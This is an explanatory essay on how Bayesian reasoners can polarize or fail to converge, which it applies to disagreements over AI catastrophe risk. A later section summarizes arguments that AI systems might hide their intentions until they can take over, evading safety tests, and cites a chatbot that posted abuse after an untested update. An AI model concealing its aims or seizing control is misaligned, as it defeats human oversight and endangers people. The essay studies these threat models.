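Each group judged the study that supported its original view to be the better one, and reported becoming surer of that view. The psychologists Ross and Anderson wrote in 1982 that such behavior contrasts with "any normative strategy imaginable" for taking in new evidence.

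Jern and colleagues imagine two participants who follow Bayes's rule exactly. Alice gives deterrence a probability of 80%, and Bob gives it 20%. Each also thinks that most experts probably hold the opposite view, so Alice gives a 20% probability to an expert consensus in favor of deterrence, and Bob gives it 80%. They agree that a study reaches the true answer 90% of the time if the consensus is right, but is equally likely to come out either way if the consensus is wrong, because the researchers' bias interferes.

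Alice then reads one study on each side. The probability of this split is 25% if the experts are wrong (0.5 × 0.5) and 9% if they are right (0.9 × 0.1). She thinks the experts are probably wrong if deterrence is real, so the average probability of the split is then 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 9% = 21.8%. If deterrence is not real, she thinks they are probably right, and the average is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 9% = 12.2%. Her likelihood ratio is 21.8/12.2, or about 1.79, and her probability that deterrence is real rises from 80% to 88%. Bob's ratio is the inverse, and his probability falls from 20% to 12%.

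A single study moves Alice and Bob in the same direction. After they read only the study against deterrence, Alice's probability falls from 80% to 67% and Bob's from 20% to 7%. The students reported similar shifts after seeing only the results of each study.

In a second model, the death penalty's deterrent effect has a strength from 1 to 4, and the participants call the penalty effective if the strength is 3 or 4. A study reports the true strength 70% of the time and each of the other three values 10% of the time. Alice thinks 4 is the most likely strength, and Bob thinks 1 is. One study then reports a 1 and another a 4, and each person concludes that the result against their view was probably noise. Alice's confidence that the penalty is effective rises from 80% to 85%, and Bob's falls from 20% to 15%.

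In the second model, enough studies would reveal the true strength, and Alice and Bob would agree. In the first, if half of an endless series of studies favored deterrence, both would become certain that the experts were wrong. But they would not know whether deterrence is real and the experts deny it, or it is not real and the experts affirm it, because the two cases give every sequence of studies the same probability. Alice would end 94% confident that deterrence is real, and Bob 6%.

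Jern and colleagues apply the same approach to an experiment that Plous published in 1991. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became more certain that it is unsafe. The containment is evidence of safety to someone who thinks breakdowns are inevitable, but the breakdown is evidence against safety to someone who thinks a safe plant would not break down at all.

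### What this does not excuse

Jern and colleagues say that their models do not show why the students diverged. Nobody asked the students what they thought of the experts, so the models show only that the results do not prove the students were irrational. When Jern and colleagues drew the probabilities in such models at random, beliefs diverged in 5% to 12% of trials.

Alice's ratio of 1.79 depends on her opinion of the experts, not of the death penalty. An opponent who shared her view of the experts would have to multiply his odds by the same 1.79, moving him toward believing in deterrence. Someone who distrusts a study only because of its conclusion therefore cannot use these models as a defense.

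A Bayesian cannot expect to become surer of a claim whatever the evidence turns out to be. Before reading the two studies, Alice gives a 40% probability to a split, 30% to both finding deterrence and 30% to neither finding it. Her probability for deterrence would become 88% after a split, 96% if both found it and 54% if neither did. The weighted average of these is the 80% she started with. For every Bayesian, the weighted average of the possible posteriors equals the prior. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst points out that standard Bayesian assumptions therefore make predictable polarization irrational, whatever a person's background beliefs. He defends it by giving up some of those assumptions. In the envelope example, Petra and Quentin can predict the gap, but neither can predict which way their own opinion will move.

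People also scrutinize arguments unequally. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer examining arguments against their beliefs, search harder for refutations, and so judge those arguments to be weaker. Some extra checking is reasonable, because a surprising result is more likely to come from a faulty study. But a person who looks for flaws mostly on one side will find most of them there, and should allow for this when weighing what he finds.

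Real people may also polarize less than the 1979 results suggest. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people and got very similar results with the same analysis. But everyone in the original experiment read the same mix of evidence, so it had no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence for and against the death penalty, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. They add that no replication has found polarization by measuring opinions before and after, instead of asking people how much their opinions had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence does polarize people, but infrequently.

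### Unlimited evidence of uncertain meaning

In the earlier example, everyone knew that the test came out positive 60% of the time if H was true and 30% of the time if H was false. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) ask what happens when people are slightly unsure of such figures and receive endless evidence.

In their main example, the world is in one of two states, A or B, which nobody observes directly. Everyone sees the same series of signals, each an *a* or a *b*. In a given state, the signals are independent and each has the same probability of being an *a*, but people don't know exactly what that probability is. Petra therefore has two densities. f_A(p) describes how likely she thinks it is that *a* makes up a fraction p of the signals if the state is A, and f_B(p) does the same for state B. Both are above zero for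 every p, so she rules out no frequency in either state.

After n signals, k of which are *a*, the probability of the sequence in state A is

∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ f_A(p) dp

For state B, f_B replaces f_A. As n grows, the term pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ becomes negligible except where p is very close to the observed frequency k/n. If that frequency approaches ρ, each integral is approximately the density at ρ times a factor that is the same for both states. The factor cancels when we divide one integral by the other. If Petra's prior for A is π, her posterior for A therefore approaches

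1 / [1 + ((1 − π)/π) × f_B(ρ)/f_A(ρ)]

Her final odds on A are her prior odds times f_A(ρ)/f_B(ρ). The infinitely many signals together count as a single observation, the frequency ρ, with a finite likelihood ratio. In Savage's case the combined ratio grows without limit and eventually overwhelms any nonzero prior, but here it approaches a finite limit, so the prior always influences her final odds.

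Suppose that Petra gives state A a probability of 1/3 and Quentin gives it 2/3. Petra expects *a* to make up 70% of signals in state A and 30% in state B, while Quentin expects 72% and 28%. Each is 99% sure that their own figures are right to within half a percentage point. Each spreads the remaining 1% of probability evenly over all frequencies from 0 to 100%, in case the signals mean something else.

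The frequency turns out to be 70%. Petra's density at that point is 0.01 + 0.99/0.01 = 99.01 for state A and 0.01 for state B, so her likelihood ratio is 9,901. Her odds on A rise from 1/2 to about 4,950, a probability of 99.98%. But 70% is outside both ranges Quentin expected. His density there is 0.01 for both states, so his ratio is 1 and he stays at 66.7%.

| Long-run frequency of *a* | Petra's final probability for A | Quentin's final probability for A |
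|---|---|---|
| 28% | 33.3% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 0.005% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 70% | 99.98% | 66.7% |
| 72% | 33.3% | 99.995% |

Both learn the frequency, whatever it is, but at each frequency in the table they end at least 33 points apart on the state. Petra is 99% sure that the signals will lead her to the truth. But she sees only a 0.02% chance that the frequency falls in either of Quentin's ranges, so she is almost certain that he will end exactly where he started. Quentin thinks the same about her, so both expect the gap to grow from 33 points to about 55.

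These expectations can affect what people do before any signals arrive. In an example like one from Acemoglu and colleagues, Petra owns an asset that will pay one dollar in state A and nothing in state B. She would sell it now for 33 cents, and Quentin thinks it is worth 67 cents, so he expects to gain about 33 cents by buying now. But he also thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the signals will soon convince him of A while Petra still values the asset at 33 cents. He would then gain 67 cents by buying it, so waiting is worth 2/3 × 67, or about 44 cents, and he waits. If both had known the frequencies exactly, he would have gained nothing by waiting, because Petra's price would have risen along with his.

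### Why this does not contradict Blackwell and Dubins

Petra and Quentin satisfy absolute continuity in both directions, since neither gives probability zero to any range of frequencies, so by the theorem their opinions about future signals merge. After enough signals, both put the probability that the next one is an *a* very close to 70%, and they agree about every other event in the stream too.

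But the state is not an event in the stream, and the signals don't identify it, because Petra and Quentin both consider any frequency possible in either state. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that people usually care about something other than future signals. For example, economists judging a policy want to know its effect, not other researchers' future estimates of it.

In the standard model, each person is certain how often a signal will appear in each state, so the signal's long-run frequency identifies the state. Acemoglu and colleagues object that such a person never questions the model, however badly it fits the evidence. Petra and Quentin were in this position when they considered only coin biases of 30% and 75%.

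### How little uncertainty is enough

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even a small doubt about the meaning of the signals can cause a substantial disagreement. As the uncertainty shrinks to nothing, each person becomes nearly certain of learning the true state. But for every standard model, there is some way of adding uncertainty that leaves both people nearly certain they will still disagree substantially, however small the uncertainty is.

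The construction resembles the numerical example. Each person's expected range becomes narrower, and the two ranges move closer together without overlapping. If Petra expected 70.00% and Quentin 70.02%, each to within 0.005 percentage points, their final probabilities would be as far apart as before. Only the number of signals needed to tell the two frequencies apart would increase.

The theorem does not imply that every small uncertainty has this effect. If Petra and Quentin had the same densities and were nearly certain of the same frequencies, each would expect the other to learn the truth too. The example also requires Quentin to treat 70% as no better evidence for A than 50%, although he expected 72%. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this kind of reversal with the case of a country suspected of having a secret nuclear weapons program. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like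 proof, but if inspectors found it everywhere, they would doubt their instruments. This is a convincing reason to distrust extreme results, but a less convincing reason to distrust a result two percentage points from what someone expected. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that agreement can fail even if a higher frequency of *a* never counts against A, although the two people are then no longer nearly certain that it will fail.

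Another of their theorems rules out sudden changes of interpretation by assuming uniform convergence. This means that as the uncertainty shrinks, each person's likelihood ratios approach their limits at a common pace throughout a region around each expected frequency. Agreement then survives only if each person would become certain of the right state at the frequency the other expects. This depends on the tails of their densities, meaning how fast the densities fall with distance from the expected frequency.

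Suppose Petra expects *a* to make up 60% of signals in state A and 40% in state B, while Quentin expects 80% and 20%. The frequency turns out to be 60%. Quentin was off by 20 points if the state is A and by 40 if it is B, so he considers the result evidence for A. The strength of that evidence depends on how much less likely he thinks a 40-point error is than a 20-point error.

If his density is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the errors are two and four standard deviations, and the likelihood ratio is about 400. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the errors are four and eight standard deviations, and the ratio is about 26 billion. As his uncertainty shrinks, he becomes certain of A, just as Petra does. Exponential densities also have tails thin enough for the two to end up agreeing.

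With a thick, or polynomial, tail, the density falls only as a power of the distance. If it falls as the square, an error of 40 points is a quarter as likely as an error of 20, however small the overall uncertainty. That ratio of 4 moves Quentin from 50% to 80%, while Petra is almost certain of A. Thick tails can come from ordinary doubts about one's own model. For example, someone who thinks errors follow a normal curve but does not know how wide it is can end up with a *t*-distribution, which has polynomial tails.

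People with smooth, thick-tailed doubts disagree substantially only if they also expected noticeably different frequencies. If Petra and Quentin expect 70% and 72% and have the same thick tails, the ratio is (42/2)² = 441. Starting from 50%, Quentin reaches 99.8%, so the disagreement hardly matters.

### Agreement that does not last

Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that people who will eventually disagree can first agree for a long time. If opinions would merge in the standard model and the uncertainty is small enough, the expected disagreement falls below any chosen level and stays there for any chosen number of signals. The table illustrates this using the example with expected frequencies of 70% and 72%. It gives each person's probability for A if exactly 70% of the signals so far have been *a*.

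| Signals | Petra | Quentin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.95% |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 92% |
| 20,000 | 99.98% | 67% |

In a sample of 1,000, chance alone typically moves the frequency by about 1.4 points, so Quentin can easily believe that the true frequency is 72%. The observed frequency is also much closer to 72% than to 28%. Someone who observed the two of them at this point would think the evidence had settled the matter. In a sample of 20,000, however, the typical error is only about 0.3 of a point, so Quentin can no longer blame chance, and he concludes that the signals don't mean what he thought.

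How long such agreement lasts varies from case to case. Acemoglu and colleagues plot one in which each person's uncertainty is about one part in a thousand, and the expected disagreement starts to grow rapidly after only about 30 signals. But the later disagreement may not matter if a decision has to be made while the two people still agree.

### Disagreement about what happened

So far, Petra and Quentin have agreed about what they observed. Suppose instead the result of the test for H is on a smudged printout. After looking at it, Petra is 90% sure the result was positive, and Quentin is only 30% sure. Bayes's rule does not apply directly, because neither has learned anything for certain.

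The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases, now called Jeffrey conditioning. It takes the probability that H would have given each possible result, and weights it by the new probability of that result:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | positive) × P_new(positive) + P_old(H | negative) × P_new(negative)

The rule applies if looking at the printout changes only a person's opinion about what the result is, and not about what each result would mean. If the person gives one result a probability of 1, the rule reduces to Bayes's rule.

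If both people start at 50% for H and accept the test's usual figures of 60% and 30%, a positive result would raise H to 66.7% and a negative one would lower it to 36.4%. Petra's new probability is 0.9 × 66.7% + 0.1 × 36.4% = 63.6%, and Quentin's is 45.5%. They have polarized even though they had the same prior and likelihoods.

It is less clear what it means for two people to share uncertain evidence. Suppose that before seeing the printout, Petra thinks there is a 50% chance that the result was positive, and Quentin thinks there is a 10% chance. On one interpretation, they share the evidence if it leaves them both with the same new probability, such as 90%. On another, they share it if it multiplies their odds by the same factor. A factor of 9 would take Petra from 50% to 90%, but Quentin only from 10% to 50%. In *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*, Jacobs shows that a similar contrast,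 between Jeffrey's rule and a method due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, leads to different results for the same uncertain evidence.

Whether opinions merge depends on which interpretation is right. In *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, Huttegger (2015) extends the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to uncertain but "solid" evidence, which corresponds to the first interpretation, but finds that merging does not hold in general for "fluid" evidence, which corresponds to the second. Merging could fail if, for example, Petra and Quentin kept getting fainter and fainter glimpses of the printout that together never multiplied their odds by more than 9. Quentin would never get above 50%, while Petra approached 90%.

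Even when the evidence is solid, merging requires more conditions than Blackwell and Dubins needed. Stewart and Nielsen set them out in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*. At every stage, Petra and Quentin must assign the same new probabilities to everything the evidence bears on directly. Absolute continuity must hold in a stronger form, so that events with a small enough prior probability keep a small probability at every later stage. Finally, the probabilities must be martingales, so that neither Petra nor Quentin expects their own probabilities to rise or fall on average.

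Stewart and Nielsen extend Huttegger's result from two people to the kind of group that Schervish and Seidenfeld studied, which consists of a finite list of priors and all their weighted averages. The extension holds if every pair in the group meets Huttegger's conditions. Unlike Bayes's rule, Jeffrey conditioning does not generally preserve such groups, so Stewart and Nielsen had to prove their result another way.

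They also show that the group's opinions converge to a shared limit, which they call a maximally informed opinion. If the evidence is certain and eventually settles every question, this limit assigns probability 1 to each true claim and 0 to each false one. If the evidence is uncertain, the probabilities can settle somewhere in between. For example, if nobody ever gets a better look at the printout, Petra and Quentin may agree forever that the result was 90% likely to be positive, even though it was negative.

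## What happens when the evidence never settles the question?

If nobody ever gets a better look at the smudged printout, Petra and Quentin will never find out what was printed on it. A question can also stay unsettled even when every observation is clear and they agree on every likelihood. This happens when each observation is equally probable under all the hypotheses, so no amount of evidence changes anyone's odds.

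### Hypotheses that always make the same predictions

In the example of the box with the colored lights, no sequence of colors could distinguish the coin-tossing mechanism from the table. Usually the evidence can rule out some hypotheses but not others. Suppose the box shows green either 50% or 80% of the time, and that in each case the colors may come from a mechanism or from a table. After a few hundred mornings, it will be clear which frequency is right, but Petra's odds between the mechanism and the table will still be 9 to 1, and Quentin's 1 to 9. In general, evidence can shift probability from one group of indistinguishable hypotheses to another, but it doesn't change how each person divides a group's probability among its members. The same thing happened with the signals of Acemoglu and colleagues, but there it happened because the likelihoods were in doubt.

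Practical questions can depend on a difference that nobody will ever observe. Probably none do in the case of the box, but many questions about what would have happened are different. Suppose a government bans a drug before anyone takes it, and nobody studies it again. "The drug would have killed thousands" and "the drug would have been harmless" now give the same probability to everything people will observe. Yet whether the ban was a good decision depends on which is true.

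### Hypotheses that differ only above a threshold

Other hypotheses make the same predictions about everything people can observe now but different predictions about what they could observe later. Suppose Quentin is 99% confident that AI systems are safe at every level of capability and gives 1% to the alternative that they are safe below some level T and dangerous above it. Petra gives the alternative 25%. If the two hypotheses give the same probability to every test result below T, each result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so Petra and Quentin stay at 25% and 1% however many systems developers build and test below that level.

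This is consistent with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. If developers eventually cross T, and the result is plain to see, one observation will end the dispute. As with the coin whose bias changed after 1,000 tosses, the theorem does not limit how long Petra and Quentin may have to wait for that observation, which might itself be the catastrophe.

A safe record is more informative if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose ten levels of capability are still to come, and Petra divides her 25% equally among them, giving each a 2.5% probability of being the first dangerous one. Quentin divides his 1% the same way. Each level that developers pass safely rules out one possible threshold.

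| Levels passed safely | Petra: danger at some later level | Petra: danger at the next level | Quentin: danger at some later level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 5 | 14.3% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.1% |

Petra becomes less worried overall as the levels go by, but slightly more worried about the next one. She and Quentin could therefore agree that the record is reassuring and still disagree as much as ever about whether to take the next step.

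Test results below T may also count slightly against danger. Suppose each one is 1.05 times as probable if systems are safe at every level as it is if they are dangerous above T. Petra's odds of danger start at 1 to 3, and a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so she needs a combined ratio of 33 to get there. The number of results required is

ln 33 / ln 1.05 ≈ 71.7

After 72 results, Petra is just below the 1% at which Quentin started. He has moved too, to about 0.03%.

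This calculation requires the 72 results to be independent, given either hypothesis. For example, a pass gives a ratio of 1.05 if safe systems always pass the test and it has a 4.8% chance of exposing a system of a kind that will be dangerous above T. If each test independently has that chance, 72 passes give a combined ratio of about 33.5. But suppose the 4.8% is Petra's probability that such systems show any sign of danger below T, and that every test would detect the sign if it existed. She then learns from the first pass that there is no sign to find, so the other 71 passes give her no further evidence and she ends at 24.1%.

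More generally, let c be Petra's probability that systems would show some detectable sign below T if they were going to be dangerous above it. Even an unlimited number of passes has a probability of at least 1 − c if the danger is real, so the combined ratio can never exceed

1 / (1 − c)

If c is 50%, the limit is 2, and Petra's probability can never fall below 14.3%. For it to reach 1%, c must be at least 97%. So how much safety tests can reassure her depends less on the number of tests than on whether findings about today's systems carry over to much stronger ones.

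### Do findings about today's systems carry over?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that safe tests of AI systems mostly do not show how a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would behave. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that developers have to align an AI system (make it want what they intend) before it is powerful enough to kill them, and that the alignment must then hold in conditions nobody could safely test. A system that people can test without risk has no realistic option of taking over, whereas a superintelligence would have that option and know it.

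Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI system before it becomes superintelligent to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would make a good dictator of the country. He may behave well in the town because the townspeople can still stop him. They add that an AI system's mind would probably change a great deal on the way to superintelligence, so researchers who apply what they learned earlier are relying on an untested theory of how minds change. Engineers sometimes get a space probe right the first time, but they thoroughly understand what they are building, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers don't.

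An alignment researcher replied in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that this picture is too binary. Capabilities have grown continuously so far, and different skills pass the human level at different times. There will be many generations of Bobs, each with a little more responsibility than the last. For the disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher thinks it much more likely that people would see a series of increasingly large failures. On this view c is high, though people might still explain the failures away.

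The essay also calls the opposing view anti-empirical, because any good result would come from the "before" period and so count for nothing. But at least one commenter on the essay who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's worry named results that would count. This commenter's expectations would change substantially, though their overall view probably would not, if models almost never failed at safety-related tasks within their abilities, or if researchers could fully explain how the 2019 language model GPT-2 Small works.

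Continuous progress does not by itself make c high. Another reader imagines that AI systems above some capability level X can reliably hide their intentions, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y. Researchers can then catch and study deceptive systems only below X, and being bad at hiding may make those systems different from the ones that matter. Capability can grow smoothly from X to Y without researchers getting better evidence about what the systems intend. But a difference in conditions does not by itself make c low either, since, as a further reader remarks, a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

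Good and bad results need not have equal weight. Suppose Petra thinks there is a 5% chance of a warning sign below T if systems are dangerous above it, and a 1% chance of a similar sign if they are safe. The absence of a sign then favors safety by a ratio of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, while a sign favors danger by a ratio of 5 and would take her from 25% to 62.5%. She can therefore consistently give little weight to good results and a lot to bad ones. This would be inconsistent if she thought ordinary faults produced the same signs just as often in safe systems, because a sign would then also have a ratio of 1. Someone who finds good results reassuring because they think c is high has to be at least as ready to be alarmed by a sign.

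The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect useful experience in time. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect AI to spread slowly through tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. If so, people will have time to learn from each generation of systems before they depend on the next.

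The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It cites a major website that released an untested update of its chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company soon restored the chatbot, and millions of people kept using it. The episode shows that a company can be careless with a very popular product, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals or power grids, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most caution. Slow adoption also has limited bearing on c, because a developer could cross the threshold in its own laboratory before anyone else used the system. A Lawfare reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book considers it an open question what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

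### When the evidence depends on what people do

So far Petra and Quentin have watched events they could not influence. But people often see only the results of what they choose to do. The standard example is the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts.

Suppose a familiar machine pays out on 50% of plays, and an unfamiliar one pays out on 60% of plays if it is good and 30% if it is bad. A gambler who cares only about the next play should choose the unfamiliar machine if its probability of being good is above two thirds. Quentin puts that probability at 60%, so he expects the machine to pay out on 48% of plays and doesn't play it. Petra puts it at 70%, expects 51%, and plays it once while he watches. If she loses, her probability falls to 57% and his to 46%. Both now prefer the familiar machine, and playing it gives them no information about the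 other one, so their probabilities never change again. If the unfamiliar machine is good, there is a 40% chance that Petra loses that first play and both of them give up on the better machine.

A gambler who cares about the future has a reason to experiment, since a good machine would pay off for a long time. But experimenting can still cost more than it is worth. If each play matters 1% less to him than the one before, a good machine could gain him at most 0.1/0.01 = 10 payouts in present value, while a single play on a bad one would cost him 0.2 of a payout. He should then never play the machine if his probability that it is good is below about 2%.

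Economists call this incomplete learning. In 1974 Michael Rothschild considered a shop that does not know how many customers will buy at each of two prices. Even if the shop experiments in the best possible way, it may settle permanently on the less profitable price, and two shops facing the same demand may settle on different prices. In 1988 David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer studied a wider range of such problems. They showed that a person's beliefs converge under general conditions, but that the best strategy leads to the truth only in some problems, so a person can stop learning without being irrational or lazy.

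### A prior that discourages the test

Even someone who gives every possibility some probability can get stuck in this way. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) demonstrated this with AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI applies Solomonoff's idea of a prior over all computer programs to an agent that acts. It gives some probability to every environment that a program could simulate, receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each action, and always chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any such environment (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025), but the conjecture is false for some priors.

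Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary prior of this kind and any fixed rule of behavior that a computer could follow. They then add an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent obeys the rule, but gives the agent zero reward forever once it disobeys. They call this outcome hell. In one version, the agent assigns a probability of about 99% to the added environment and the remaining 1% to the ordinary prior.

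As long as the agent obeys the rule, both give every observation the same probability. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so its belief in hell stays at 99%. If it disobeyed, it would expect at most

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

The agent therefore keeps obeying as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01, even if another action would bring the maximum reward forever. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, though it differs from Quentin's refusal to consider a two-headed coin because it gives no environment a probability of zero. A single act of disobedience could refute the agent's belief in hell, but the agent never disobeys.

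The agent can still make good predictions despite this failure. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to correctly predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. Two agents with different dogmatic priors can come to agree about everything they see while each remains convinced that acting as the other does would lead to disaster.

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own beliefs recommend. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Leike proves that such an agent's results eventually approach the best available in its situation, but he warns that exploration can lead the agent into traps it cannot escape. To guarantee that the agent's losses become small on average over time, he must assume that its environment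 allows it to recover from mistakes.

### Halting and continuing

Suppose a government halts AI development below level T because its officials, like Petra, assign a 25% probability to danger above T. Nobody then builds a system that could show whether they are right, so their probability stays near 25% and they still have the same reason to continue the halt. If AI systems would have been safe at every level, people lose whatever benefits stronger systems would have brought, and may never know it. Researchers can still study existing systems during a halt, but how much they can learn about stronger ones again depends on c.

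Suppose a different government lets development continue because its officials believe that a halt would be disastrous. They may expect a rival country to take the lead, or a temporary halt to become permanent. While development continues, they see the same things whether a halt would be disastrous or harmless, so nothing corrects this belief either. Continuing produces evidence about stronger systems, but the decisive evidence may come only after someone has crossed the threshold.

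Officials in either government can truthfully say they have seen no proof that the other policy works better. This is a poor argument for either policy, because neither would produce such proof. A halt with a fixed end date would test some of the fears about halting. A small increase in capability, kept below T and under strict controls, would test some of the fears about continuing.

The policies also differ in whether their mistakes can be reversed. A government can lift a halt, but nobody can reverse an extinction, which is the kind of trap that Leike's guarantee has to exclude. Still, a halt could do permanent harm if people died for lack of a medicine that AI would have helped discover, or if a less careful developer took the lead. Officials have to estimate how likely and how bad each outcome is, and they cannot rely on experience to correct every estimate in time.

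### Evidence that only survivors can see

Some observations are impossible because nobody would be left to make them. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people therefore tend to underestimate the risk of the worst disasters. They focused mainly on natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions, but also listed AI among the threats to humanity.

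Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. In a given million years, each has a 50% chance of a huge eruption, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those and on all 500 of the others. Of the 550 surviving populations, 50, or 1 in 11, will find an eruption in their past. If they took that frequency for the true risk, they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error is larger for deadlier events. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history gives no basis for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

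Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that the conclusion leaves out part of the evidence, because people's long survival is itself a reason to think the risk is low.

Suppose people look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions, both of which humanity survived. We can compare an eruption risk of 1/2 per period with a risk of 1/11, which matches the observed frequency. The chance of surviving the 22 periods is about 1 in 515,000 if the risk is 1/2, and about 15% if it is 1/11. Survival therefore favors the lower risk by about 79,000 to 1. Among survivors, a record of exactly two eruptions favors the higher risk, as Ćirković and colleagues would expect, but only by about 15 to 1. Together, survival and the record favor the lower risk by about 5,150 to 1.

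The full likelihood shows why the record is reliable. If the risk per period is p and the chance of surviving an eruption is q, the probability of two eruptions in 22 periods, neither of them fatal, is

231 × p² × (1 − p)²⁰ × q²

The factor q² is the same for every value of p, so it cancels when we compare two values of p. The remaining factor is the likelihood for a coin that landed heads twice in 22 tosses, which is highest at p = 1/11.

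People who believe in the shadow may answer that survivors could only have observed their own survival. Thomas replies by imagining Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, who study the same record of eruptions on Earth. Jill would be alive whatever had happened on Earth, so she can treat Earth's survival as evidence. Jack knows everything she knows about the eruptions. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change their estimates of how often volcanoes erupt.

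He also considers a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than that. Normally she learns little from this about smaller fish, because they would have escaped. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no smaller fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, but her conclusions should differ because they depend on all her evidence, including what she knows about the net.

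Thomas's argument depends on a disputed question. People normally give an event the probability that matches its known chance, such as 50% for a fair coin. But under some theories, people who do not yet know who they are should give a different probability if the event affects how many people will ever exist. Thomas would keep the ordinary rule for people in ordinary situations and worry less about the strange ones. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The shadow appears only under a very specific choice of which observers to count as relevantly like oneself. It also disappears under the self-indication assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

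Whether survival counts as evidence matters for AI if the danger is a chance that people take repeatedly. Suppose the dangerous hypothesis is that each new generation of systems has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the alternative is that there is no such chance. Under the dangerous hypothesis, humanity has about a 35% chance of surviving ten generations. If humanity does survive them and survival counts as evidence, Petra's probability for the dangerous hypothesis falls from 25% to 10.4% and Quentin's from 1% to 0.35%. If survival does not count as evidence, their probabilities stay the same. With a threshold at T, however, survival below T is certain under both hypotheses, so it would not change their probabilities even if Thomas is right.

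People can learn more from accidents they survive, including how deadly such accidents tend to be. In a more general model, Ćirković and colleagues also treat the chance that a disaster is fatal as unknown, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely at first. The average estimate of that chance starts at 50%, and falls to 25% after two survived disasters and to about 8% after ten. Surviving an AI accident could therefore lead Petra and Quentin to think that such accidents are more common, and less often fatal, than they had supposed.

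A long run of safe systems can bring Petra closer to Quentin's view. But if she is right, the event that would finally convince him would also kill them both. He can learn of the danger in time only from smaller accidents or tests, and if c is low, there may be none that reveal it.

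## Has evidence so far brought the AI-risk camps closer?

Since 2022, concerned and skeptical forecasters have watched the same AI systems appear, and researchers have recorded both groups' forecasts of how capable AI systems will become and whether they will cause a catastrophe. The two groups could converge on capabilities without converging on catastrophe, much as Petra and Quentin can agree about the next coin toss and still disagree about the whole future.

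### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. They made forecasts, explained their reasoning to one another in writing, and could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations.

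According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. In percentage points, the two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Yet the participants who were most and least concerned about AI risk this century gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run questions.

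That agreement limits what the two sides can learn from the near future, because an event to which both assign the same probability cannot be evidence for one outlook over the other.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians methodically weighing evidence, but less puzzling if they were looking for evidence to confirm their views, on questions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

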